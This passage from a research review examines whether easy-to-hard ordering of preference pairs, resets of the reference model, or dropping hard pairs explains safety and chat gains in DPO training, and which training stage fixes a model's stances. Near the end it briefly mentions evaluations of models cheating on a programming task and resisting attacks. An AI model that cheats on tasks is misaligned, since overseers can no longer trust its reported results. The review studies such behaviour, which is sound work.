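| Ordinary DPO | 23.6%, 35.1% | 32.9%, 39.3% | 8.8%, 19.2% |
| Sorted, one stage | 12.2%, 24.4% | 25.7%, 39.5% | 3.3%, 13.0% |
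| Growing pool, one stage | 14.6%, 22.4% | 33.4%, 43.3% | 3.2%, 10.1% |
| Three stages with resets | 17.1%, 27.0% | 23.0%, 27.3% | 4.5%, 13.8% |
| Staged-Competence | 11.4%, 16.3% | 4.0%, 12.3% | 1.7%, 5.4% |

The sorted method gives the clearest evidence about order, because the model sees every pair equally often and the reference stays fixed, so a looser constraint from resets can't explain the results. On Llama, sorting alone achieved nearly all of the improvement on unfamiliar requests and more than half of the improvement under attack. On Yi, those shares were about three quarters and nearly half.

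The results for Qwen were different. Sorting reduced harmful answers by 7.2 points but didn't help against attacks. The growing pool helped with neither, and on its own it raised harmful answers by 0.5 points. Resets helped more, lowering harmful answers by 10.0 points on their own. Combining the pool with resets lowered them by 28.9 points, much more than the separate results would suggest.

Chance could account for some of these differences. In a single run on Qwen, sorting improved the AdvBench result by 11.0 points, hardly more than the standard deviation of 10.3 points across repeated runs of ordinary DPO. Staged-Competence improved it by 38.1 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

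Staged-Competence and the Curri-DPO method reset the reference equally often and use the same β, so resets alone can't explain the difference between them, which is 19 points for Qwen on unfamiliar requests. The difference may come from Staged-Competence's finer order within the buckets, but it also trains more often on the easier pairs in each bucket. A fair test would have to keep these extra repetitions and remove the finer order.

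Resets seem to matter more than order for ranking the held-out pairs. Over three seeds, the three methods with a fixed reference differed in pair accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on any model. Both methods with resets scored 0.9 to 3.1 points above ordinary DPO. Sorting made the models safer in the single runs but did not clearly improve their ability to recognize the preferred answer.

The improvement could come from what the model trained on last. In this curriculum, the hard pairs are those where the model's own answer resembles the harmful one, so an easy-to-hard run ends with the harmful answers the model is most inclined to give. The most recent training may suppress those answers most strongly. If so, starting with clear examples would have little to do with the improvement.

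### How resets loosen the constraint

Kumar and colleagues used the same β for every method so that any differences in results would come from the curriculum. But β limits only how far a model moves from its current reference, so once the reference moves, the same β lets the model move further in total.

In the ideal case, the rewards from successive stages add up. If the three buckets teach the same reward $r$, the final model gives each answer a probability in proportion to

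$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,3r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/(\beta/3)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Three stages with β at 0.1 are then equivalent to one run with β at about 0.033. The assumption is fairly reasonable here, because every pair in the cleaned dataset has a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. The buckets differ in difficulty, but they all favor safe answers.

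Real training stops before it reaches the ideal solution, though resets still have an effect. Suppose that all the pairs push the same quantity, the log-odds of a safe answer over an unsafe one, and that training takes many small steps. A pair's weight is σ of the negative margin, so progress slows as the margin $m$ grows. Solving for the margin after a given length of training gives

$$m + e^m - 1 = s$$

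where $s$ is proportional to the number of steps. Three stages of a third the length each replace $s$ with $s/3$, and the margins they produce add up. The table compares the results, with margins measured from the original model at β = 0.1.

| Margin after one run with a fixed reference | Total margin after three shorter stages with resets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
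| 5 | 11.6 | 2.3 |

Resets make little difference early in training, when the weights are still near 0.5. They matter more once the model ranks most pairs correctly by a wide margin and would otherwise have nearly stopped learning. In this simple case, a single run with β at 0.033 produces exactly the same total if the learning rate is three times as high to offset the smaller β in the gradient. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the gradients, so the real ratios would differ.

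The measurements are consistent with this explanation. The difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 2.5 to 3 times the difference under ordinary DPO, depending on the version of the paper, and it rose sharply after each reset. Kumar and colleagues attribute these jumps to the new information in harder pairs, but a reset would restore the weights for pairs of any difficulty.

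The drop of 0.9 to 3.0 points on MMLU could also result from moving further. In the first version of the paper, the researchers shortened each of Yi's stages from five epochs to four because longer training had slightly degraded its answers. They attributed this degradation to over-optimizing the preferences.

### Resets without an easy-to-hard order

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) also tested resets, but with shuffled data. They either replaced the reference with the current model at regular intervals or blended the current model into it at every step. They suggested that the curvature of DPO's loss disappears as the margins grow, which may make it hard to reverse an early decline in the probability of the chosen answers. Updating the reference is meant to increase the curvature again.

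In an experiment with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, updating the reference with β at 0.03 moved the model about as far from its starting point as ordinary DPO did with β at 0.01. One version replaced the reference every 512 steps in a run of about 1,256 steps, so it had two resets, as Staged-Competence does. The two values of β differ by a factor of three, which is also the factor predicted for three stages. The agreement may be partly luck, because another version, which updates the reference by blending, doesn't have three distinct stages.

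Even at an equal distance from the starting point, the models with updated references gave answers that GPT-4 rated higher on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These models also gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and the rejected answers, which suggests that they had shifted less probability to answers outside the dataset. So lowering β may not reproduce every effect of a reset, and resets could improve a model without any curriculum.

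The gains can be large. For a Llama-3-8B model trained on UltraFeedback, replacing the reference every 32 steps raised the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2 to 27.7 percent. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the ordinary DPO result from another paper, so part of the difference may come from differences in setup. A version of the model that already had chat training improved only from 40.3 to 42.8 percent.

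A fixed reference may therefore limit a model's performance, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns. But resetting it too often can also hurt performance. With a new reference every 64 steps, Pythia lost to ordinary DPO in 51.0 percent of comparisons and won 29.6 percent. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes image generators that began to get worse because their reference, after repeated updates, could no longer produce good images. The remedy was to stop updating the reference once it had moved too far from the original model. When Pattnaik and colleagues extended Curri-DPO to six stages, both reported scores were highest after the fourth.

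In one experiment, resetting the reference model helped only when the easier pairs came first. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, trained the 10.7-billion-parameter model SOLAR in two stages and reset the reference between them. They started with about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca, because the untrained model ranked more of these correctly, and then used about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. The model averaged 74.31 over four benchmarks, compared with 72.56 when they divided the data between the stages at random and 72.67 for ordinary DPO.

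This result suggests that looser regularization isn't the full explanation, since both staged runs had a reset. Most of the improvement came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, on which the ordered run scored 72.45 and the random one 67.81. But the ordered run also kept the two datasets separate, so its last stage contained only UltraFeedback. The benefit may come from finishing with that dataset rather than from its difficulty. The comparison covers one model, and the four benchmarks score fixed answers instead of text the model writes.

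Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of the first stage on UltraFeedback pairs the model had not yet trained on. The log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one rose by 13.5 on average, which is a margin of 1.35 with β at 0.1. If the original reference had stayed in place, a pair with this average margin would have started the second stage with a weight of 0.21. Resetting the reference raised that starting weight to 0.5.

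### Controls that would isolate the order

The methods table and appendices in Kumar and colleagues include no run with a lower β, with hard buckets first, or with random buckets and resets. The most informative addition would be a run of Staged-Competence with random difficulty scores and everything else unchanged. The model would still go through three stages with two resets and see some pairs more often than others, but the pairs would no longer run from easy to hard. If this version were as safe as the original, the easy-to-hard order would not be responsible for the improvement.

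A shuffled run with β near 0.033 would test the looser constraint more directly. The test should include several values of β and several learning rates, and compare models that have moved equally far from the original, because the same β can lead to different amounts of movement. If ordinary DPO became as safe as Staged-Competence at the same distance, developers could get the benefit by changing one setting, without scoring or sorting the pairs.

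Reversing both the order of the buckets and the order of the pairs within them would test whether the direction of the curriculum matters. The reversed version would repeat the hard pairs, so the researchers would also need to compare easy-first and hard-first versions that use every pair equally often. If easy-first training still produced safer models over several seeds, with the same resets and about the same movement from the original model, that would be good evidence that order has an effect.

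## Is it the order or the selection of data that helps?

An easy-to-hard curriculum might help because training on clear pairs prepares a model for subtle ones. It might instead help because the hardest pairs do harm, and leaving them until late may limit the damage. If so, a developer could get the same benefit by deleting those pairs and shuffling the rest.

### Training on the easy pairs alone

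Gao and colleagues tested both order and selection on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla dataset. They sorted the pairs by validation loss and compared three versions of DPO:

- all the pairs in random order;
- all the pairs from easy to hard;
- only the easiest pairs, shuffled (half of UltraFeedback or 60 percent of Argilla).

Each run made one pass over its data, and the researchers used three random seeds. They tuned the learning rate for the random order and kept it for the other two versions, which should, if anything, favor the random order. They then used a reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers to 805 chat prompts beat GPT-4 Turbo's.

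In the sorted runs, the win rate rose while the model trained on easy pairs and fell once it reached the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 percent across the four models. Before the hard pairs began, the sorted runs did about as well as the runs on shuffled easy pairs. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from leaving out the hard pairs and little from the order.

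That conclusion fits their results well, but the comparison may confound order with learning rate. If the learning rate fell during each run, a model halfway through a sorted run was still training at a fairly high rate, whereas a model at the end of a run on the easy half had finished its schedule.

Leaving out more pairs isn't always better. Performance also suffered when Gao and colleagues kept only a small share of very easy pairs.

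### Tests of other explanations

Gao and colleagues used Mistral-7B and the Argilla data to check three other possible reasons for the decline. One was wrong labels, but reversing the labels of the hardest pairs didn't help.

They also tested whether the model was forgetting the easy pairs. They filled part of each batch with pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset and the rest with pairs in sorted order, so the model never stopped seeing easy examples. The win rate still fell. By the logic of the test for extinction proposed earlier, the hard pairs caused the decline, not the absence of easy ones, although this experiment measured general chat quality rather than a particular value.

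Raising or lowering the learning rate neither prevented the decline nor delayed it.

The label test was run on Argilla, the cleaner of the two datasets, so it is weaker evidence about UltraFeedback, where the decline was larger and some pairs are known to be mislabeled. But correcting UltraFeedback's labels with a reward model raised Mistral's win rate only from 12.5 to 13.1 percent, which is some evidence that label errors were not the main cause there either.

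Gao and colleagues prefer the explanation that the hardest pairs are beyond the model's ability, because the best share of the data to train on rose from 64 percent for their smallest model to 81 percent for their largest. They estimated these shares by training each size ten times on sorted Argilla data and fitting a parabola to the win rates. A parabola always has a single peak, so the percentages are rough estimates, but the trend supports the explanation. A model with 7 billion parameters also did slightly worse when the data was ordered by a smaller model's validation losses instead of its own.

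### What the easy pairs leave out

Gao and colleagues turned the finding into a method called Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it from easy to hard. It raised Mistral's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5 to 28.9 percent. The length-adjusted win rate, which corrects for a judge's preference for long answers, rose less, from 15.1 to 27.1 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their method favors longer answers and suspect a bias in the data. One would expect this if the chosen answer in an easy pair is often the longer one.

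The method also made the models somewhat worse at mathematics. Mistral's score on GSM8K dropped the most, but the other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower than after ordinary DPO. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of half raised Mistral's score to 28.6 percent, nearly the level of ordinary DPO. So training on the pairs between the 50th and 60th percentiles of difficulty seems to have taught or preserved something that the chat benchmark didn't measure.

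Pang, Zhu and colleagues (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026) later compared Selective DPO with ordinary DPO and their own method, MixDPO. MixDPO sorts the pairs by rating gap, applies DPO to most of them, and ends with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the hardest pairs. The table gives length-adjusted and then raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last row is for a model that already had chat training.

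| Model and data | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4%, 16.8% | 8.9%, 30.4% | 14.4%, 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1%, 4.7% | 3.9%, 5.5% | 7.7%, 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4%, 3.6% | 3.1%, 5.6% | 3.5%, 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9%, 12.2% | 3.6%, 5.2% | 9.2%, 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.5%, 20.3% | 3.3%, 1.1% | 29.5%, 25.6% |

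In the first row, Selective DPO nearly doubled the raw win rate but didn't improve the length-adjusted one, so the gain may have come mostly from longer answers. In the last row, it did far worse than ordinary DPO. A result as low as 1.1 percent suggests that competitors may have tuned their version of the method badly. Even so, the benefit of dropping hard pairs appears to depend a good deal on the judge and the starting model.

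### Sorting first and changing the loss for hard pairs

Pang and colleagues agree that hard pairs are bad training data for DPO. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels of UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3-8B on each set separately. Training on easier sets produced higher win rates. DPO training on 2,000 pairs whose two answers had identical ratings lowered the model's win rate.

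MixDPO differs from Gao and colleagues' approach in how it handles these pairs. When two answers are very similar, DPO can make both less likely. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this because it only raises the probability of the chosen answer. On UltraFeedback, MixDPO uses supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5, about an eighth of the dataset.

To separate the parts of the method, Pang and colleagues compared four versions on Llama-3-8B:

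1. DPO on all the pairs in random order.
2. DPO on all the pairs, sorted from easy to hard.
3. DPO on the sorted pairs, stopping before the hardest ones.
4. DPO on the sorted pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the hardest ones.

The first two versions differ only in order, and the sorted one had better win rates. Using the hardest pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of discarding them noticeably raised the length-adjusted win rate and lowered the raw win rate only slightly. Pang and colleagues suggest that the last stage counteracts DPO's tendency to make answers too long.

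The gain disappeared or reversed under several changes:

- **More fine-tuning.** When supervised fine-tuning covered all pairs with a gap below 1, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4 to 6.5 percent. With a limit of 1.5, which covers about half of the dataset, it was 3.8 percent, almost the same as before preference training.
- **Another difficulty score.** Sorting by a reward model's scores gave 7.1 percent, and sorting by the distance between the answers' embeddings gave 8.8 percent. Both are below the 9.4 percent of ordinary DPO.
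- **A small swap.** The researchers exchanged the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth. The length-adjusted win rate dropped to 8.7 percent, although the raw one stayed high at 30.3 percent.
- **Another benchmark.** On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, MixDPO lowered Llama's win rate from 20.4 to 16.6 percent.

The swap is the most worrying of these results. Both groups of pairs have small rating gaps, and LLM ratings are noisy enough that many pairs could easily have ended up in the other group. Exchanging the groups should therefore barely change the results of a robust method. Pang and colleagues report standard errors for the sample of test prompts but no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

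### A falling learning rate can turn sorting into selection

Even a comparison that changes only the order may partly test selection. Pang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls slowly at first, then faster, and levels off near zero. At a fraction $t$ of the way through training, it is

$$\eta(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_0\,\big(1 + \cos \pi t\big)$$

where $\eta_0$ is the highest rate. In a shuffled run, the hardest half of the pairs gets half of the total learning rate, on average. In a sorted run it comes last and gets only 18 percent. The hardest tenth gets 0.2 percent instead of 10 percent, so the model hardly learns from it at all. Sorting the data under this schedule is close to deleting the hardest pairs.

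In the pretraining experiments of Luo and colleagues, the best data came last, so a falling learning rate weakened the curriculum. In a preference curriculum, the least useful pairs may come last, and a falling rate would reduce their influence and make sorting look better than it is. Researchers could repeat the comparison with a constant learning rate. They could also keep the random order but give each pair the weight it would have had in the sorted run. If this shuffled run did as well as the sorted one, the order itself would not have helped.

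### Random stages as a control

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that order helps. They compared curricula that go through nine groups of pairs with a control that also has nine stages but assigns the pairs to them at random. Both the curricula and the control replace the reference model whenever the current model has moved too far from it. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, averaged over five seeds.

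| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Ordered by prompt complexity | 8.12 | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Ordered by rating gap | 8.28 | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Ordered by both, best fixed route | 8.48 | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Ordered by both, self-paced | 8.52 | 41.8% | 35.6% |

The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.05 points on MT-Bench and 1 point on Arena-Hard, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, which suggests that stages and reference updates don't help by themselves. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset with human rankings. In a blind comparison on 300 prompts, people preferred the curriculum model 58 percent of the time and the ordinary DPO model 27 percent.

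The advantage also held with a larger model. With Llama-3-70B, the fixed route scored 53.2 percent on Arena-Hard, against 48.5 percent for ordinary DPO. Bad labels also hurt the curriculum less. When the researchers reversed 20 percent of the labels at random, ordinary DPO lost 0.47 points on MT-Bench and the curriculum lost 0.30.

Three details make the cause less certain. First, the learning rate again followed a cosine schedule after a short warm-up. If a single schedule covered all nine stages, the hardest group got about 0.3 percent of the total learning rate in the ordered runs, while the random runs spread the hard pairs evenly across the schedule. The control therefore doesn't rule out that the ordered runs benefited from selection, because the low learning rate would have nearly excluded the hardest pairs. Second, the reference model changes only when the trained model has moved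 far enough, so an ordered run may have had more reference updates than a random one, which would have constrained it less. Third, no run went from hard to easy, so the experiment can't show whether the direction matters or only the grouping of similar pairs.

Their own measurements also cast doubt on the idea that a curriculum helps by postponing noisy gradients from similar answers. Gradient variance was about twice as high for pairs with clear differences as for pairs with small ones, assuming "high" in their table refers to the size of the rating gap. Ordering by prompt complexity alone didn't improve MT-Bench scores, but combining it with the rating gap added a further 0.20 points, which the theory doesn't readily explain.

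### Five schedules for reasoning problems

None of these three preference studies tested a hard-to-easy order. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested two such orders, but for reasoning rather than preferences. They used three kinds of artificial problems whose difficulty they could set exactly: word problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before, problems in which the model adds up a list of quantities, and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models trained on easier problems and then took tests that included harder ones.

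The researchers compared five schedules with the same number of training steps:

- random sampling from all difficulty levels;
- one level at a time, from easy to hard;
- one level at a time, from hard to easy;
- a pool that starts with the easiest level and adds harder ones;
- a pool that starts with the hardest level and adds easier ones.

They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, using both supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. No schedule consistently beat random sampling. The table shows accuracy on the hardest test problems before training, after reinforcement learning in random order, and after reinforcement learning from easy to hard.

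| Model | Chained steps: before, random, easy to hard | Adding a list: before, random, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3%, 27%, 28% | 0%, 53%, 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44%, 87%, 87% | 10%, 87%, 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20%, 28%, 30% | 51%, 59%, 58% |

Training made a large difference, but the two orders ended within 2 points of each other. With 128 test problems per difficulty level, sampling error alone is about 1 to 2 points. The error bars come from resampling the test results, not repeated training, so they omit variation between runs. Still, if order had a benefit large enough to matter in practice, it should have appeared somewhere among so many combinations of model, task and method.

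The pools also partly tested selection. For the problems with chained steps, the pool that started easy had about six times as many examples from the easiest level as from the hardest, and the pool that started hard had the reverse. Neither had a consistent advantage. Gao and colleagues, however, found that hard pairs did harm. The results may differ because a hard reasoning problem has a definite answer and a reliable label, while a hard preference pair may be ambiguous, and training on it may teach the model very little about which answer people prefer.

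### Whether shaping predicts this result

Shaping is necessary when a learner succeeds so rarely that the trainer has nothing to reward. That was seldom the case in these experiments. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B solved 39 percent of the hardest training problems with chained steps. Random sampling also provides a rough curriculum of its own, because it includes easier problems from the start. The model could earn rewards on those while it was still failing the others, and as it improved, more of the hard problems came within reach.

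Even starting with the hardest level wasn't a severe test. Llama-3.2-1B's lowest success rate on any level of the list problems used in training was 4 percent. If every problem had that success rate and each group contained 8 answers, 28 percent of the groups would still be useful because they would contain both a success and a failure. Some problems are probably far harder than others, so the true share would be lower, but the model could also earn partial rewards for giving its answer in the right form.

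Shaping theory therefore predicts that order has little or no effect on final accuracy, which is what Mordig and colleagues found. The theory makes no prediction for supervised fine-tuning, where the model doesn't have to produce a correct solution before learning from one. The null result is a good reason to doubt that reasoning curricula are generally useful, but it isn't evidence against shaping.

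The theory could still predict a faster start. Mordig and colleagues compared final results after a fixed number of steps, and they note that a curriculum might affect the speed of learning. They also tested only fixed schedules, whereas in simulations by Tong and colleagues, a rule that adjusted difficulty to the learner's progress worked better than random levels. A stronger test of shaping would use problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts, with few easier ones in the random mixture. If an easy-to-hard order didn't help there, that would be evidence against the theory.

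### A reward model that learned best from easy to hard

Order did seem to help in training a reward model. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained models to judge answers in 72 languages, using supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples in which a larger model had explained its judgment. It compared random order, English first, sorting by difficulty and combinations of these. Sorting from easy to hard gave the best results on validation data from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset.

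They selected examples in the opposite way from Gao and colleagues. After a smaller model had judged every example five times, they discarded the ones it always got right and favored those it usually got wrong. The "easy" examples at the start of this curriculum were therefore already fairly difficult, and the hardest ones stayed in the data. They also kept only examples where the larger model's judgment matched the known correct answer, which probably removed many ambiguous or mislabeled ones. Hard examples may be useful once a developer has checked their labels.

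The evidence that order helps is modest. Trying several schedules and keeping the one that does best on a single validation set tends to overstate its advantage. The difficult examples also came disproportionately from two sources, one on general knowledge and one on safety, so sorting by difficulty probably changed the mix of subjects over the course of training. The result still matters for learned values because a reward model's judgments can determine which answers count as chosen in later preference training.

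### Small gains in pretraining

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on a fixed set of text samples. They sorted the samples by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs, and compared each order with a random one. They also made comparisons with reversed orders.

The effects were skill-specific. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, with the largest gains in the smallest models and none at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order also caused the output layer to deteriorate late in training, which sorting largely prevented. This difference nearly disappeared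 at 410 million.

Reversing the verb-variety order in a small model removed much of the gain in accuracy, so the direction of the order mattered, at least for that score. But sorting also changed when the model saw code, scientific abstracts and ordinary web pages, so the benefit may have come from the order of subjects rather than from easier language.

Li and colleagues found similar gains from preference curricula at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the advantage of Staged-Competence increased with model size. If order mainly helped models with little capacity, we would expect these gains to shrink as models grow. Preference training is much shorter than pretraining and may stop while the effects of order are still large, so those effects needn't change with model size in the same way as in pretraining.

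### Values, skills and style

The studies' measurements differ as much as the data they ordered. The "seeds" column shows the number of repeated training runs in the main comparison of orders.

| Study | What was ordered | Random order? | Reversed order? | Seeds | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Preference pairs, by validation loss | Yes | No | 3 | Chat quality | Dropping hard pairs helped; order added little |
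| Pang and colleagues | Preference pairs, by rating gap | Yes | No | None reported | Chat quality | Sorting helped; the full method was fragile |
| Li and colleagues | Preference pairs, by prompt complexity and rating gap | Yes, including random stages | No | 5 | Chat quality, with some reasoning and coding | Order helped |
| Mordig and colleagues | Reasoning problems, by number of steps or characters | Yes | Yes | None reported | Reasoning skill | No consistent effect |
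| Anugraha and colleagues | Judging tasks, by a smaller model's success | Yes | None named in the main text | Not given in the main text | Agreement with preference labels | Easy to hard was best |
| *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* | Pretraining text, by word and verb statistics | Yes | Yes, for one score | 3 for the two smallest models | Language skills and stability | Mixed; effects shrank with size |

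No study in the table directly tests whether order changes a model's values. Chat benchmark scores depend on helpfulness, but also on skill, length and style. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the gain on MT-Bench was about twice as large for mathematics (0.73 points) as for writing (0.36) or role-play (0.38), which suggests that it reflects skill more than values.

TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring values, although knowledge also affects the score. Three of Gao and colleagues' four models scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO, and the fourth scored 2.9 points higher. MixDPO raised Llama's score by 2.0 points and lowered Mistral's by 1.1. Neither method had a consistent effect on truthfulness, even where it clearly raised the chat win rate.

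Staged-Competence measured a value-laden behavior, refusing harmful requests, and the case for dropping hard pairs is weaker there. Kumar and colleagues had cleaned their data, so even the hardest pairs had clear labels, and the model had the most to learn from those pairs because it tended to favor the harmful answer in them. They didn't test selection by difficulty, but training on only the easiest half of the pairs, with the same resets, would show whether a model can learn to refuse without the hard ones.

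## Which training stage fixes a model's values

The order of preference pairs can change a model's values only if preference training changes them at all. Before that training, the model goes through pretraining and usually supervised fine-tuning. If one of those stages has largely settled the model's values, a developer who wants to change them should work on that stage rather than on the order of the pairs.

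### Tracking stances through training

Bhatia and colleagues measured a model's positions at regular intervals during post-training. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries, and removed the purely factual questions. They then chose 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

At every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent of them. Averaging over all the answers on topic $T$ gives a probability $v_s(T)$ for each stance $s$. For a training stage that runs from checkpoint $t$ to checkpoint $t'$, the researchers define

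$$\text{drift magnitude} = v_{s,t'}(T) - v_{s,t}(T), \qquad \text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps until the probability is near its extreme}}{\text{all steps in the stage}}$$

"Near" means within the 95 percent confidence interval of the highest or lowest value the probability reaches. If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.30 to 0.70 over 6,000 steps and is near its peak by step 600, the drift magnitude is 0.40 and the drift time is 0.10 (600/6,000).

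The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama was much more likely to be neutral about immigration, with a drift magnitude of 0.38 and a drift time of only 0.09. When trained on Alpaca instead, the same model became hardly more neutral (0.01) but more supportive of immigration (0.15).

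These changes match the stances in the data. Among the WildChat examples on these topics, 72.3 percent were neutral, while 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals rather than balanced answers, so the model probably learned part of its neutrality from an older chatbot's refusals. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the models learned the stances as a side effect.

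### Small changes from standard preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with DPO, PPO or SimPO. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method, uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, with a target for the difference.

They conclude that preference training rarely changes the values that SFT has set. Their UltraFeedback results support this best for DPO, which changed the probability of support by at most 0.07 on the three topics they tabulate, although it made neutral answers 0.10 to 0.13 less likely. The other methods had larger effects on one topic, support for action on climate change, which PPO raised by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. SimPO's effect is not so far below the 0.38 change from SFT on immigration.

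SFT also came first in every run. It may set a model's stances because it trains the model to reproduce whole answers, or because a base model has no settled way of answering such questions and learns one in whichever post-training stage comes first. Running preference training before SFT could distinguish these explanations.

### Pairs without a value gap

Standard preference data may have little effect because the two answers in a pair usually take the same position. The researchers measured this as the distance between the stance probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The distance is 0 if both answers are equally neutral, and about 1.41 if one clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. The distance was very small for most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where the answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

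This limits what a curriculum built from such data could do. Two answers can get very different ratings while expressing the same values, for example when a clear answer about immigration is rated far above a rambling one that makes the same argument. Sorting such pairs by the difference in rating would sort them by the difference in writing quality, and no order would teach the model a position on immigration.

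To test a wide value gap, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in the other, the opposing answer always was. The table shows how much the probability of an opposing stance rose in the smallest Llama model when opposing answers were chosen. The first number in each cell is for the model with SFT on WildChat, and the second is for the model with SFT on Alpaca.

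| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.90, 0.68 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Immigration | 0.08, 0.37 | 0.46, 0.26 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Climate change action | 0.04, 0.42 | 0.57, 0.11 | 0.02, −0.03 |
| Progressive economic policy | 0.06, 0.54 | 0.63, 0.31 | 0.01, 0.09 |

Preference training can therefore change a model's values a great deal. The synthetic pairs moved the model much further than UltraFeedback did, and the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. With the reported batch size and three passes over the data, DPO took only about 890 steps on the synthetic pairs, compared with about 5,700 on UltraFeedback.

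The researchers describe DPO as strengthening stances the model already favors and only partly reversing others. That fits the immigration results, but on abortion DPO moved the WildChat model almost entirely to the opposing side. They also attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, but the same penalty applied to the Alpaca model, and PPO moved that model further than DPO did on three of these four topics.

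A better explanation may be that PPO can reward only the answers a model produces. Animals need shaping for the same reason, since a trainer can reward only what the animal already does. The WildChat model mostly gave neutral answers, many of them probably refusals, so PPO may have had few opposing answers to reinforce. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and the contrast comes from a single model. The corresponding table for Qwen after Alpaca training apparently contains a copying error, because it repeats Llama's drift magnitudes to the last digit.

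The comparison between methods is also complicated by the learning rate, which was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO or SimPO, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger steps. The researchers suggest that SimPO has a smaller effect because its training signal fades once a pair reaches the target margin. But a pair exactly at the target still has half of the maximum weight, so the low learning rate could be just as important.

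The paper's advice on β also needs correcting. The paper states that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to its reference, but a smaller β normally lets the model move further away, as the paper reports for PPO.

### The same pattern in Gemini

A comparison of much larger models also points to the stages before reinforcement learning. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 post from Google DeepMind, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data. They then compared the results with the released models, which had also gone through the later stages.

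The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also used automated judges to look for unwanted behavior in answers to 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models and the released ones behaved very similarly, which surprised the team. They caution that other model families, or later versions of Gemini, may differ.

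A reader of Google DeepMind's post pointed out that the comparison includes no results for models without SFT, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Another reader suggested that the company's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. If so, the result would reflect how one company trains its models rather than a general limit on what later stages can do.

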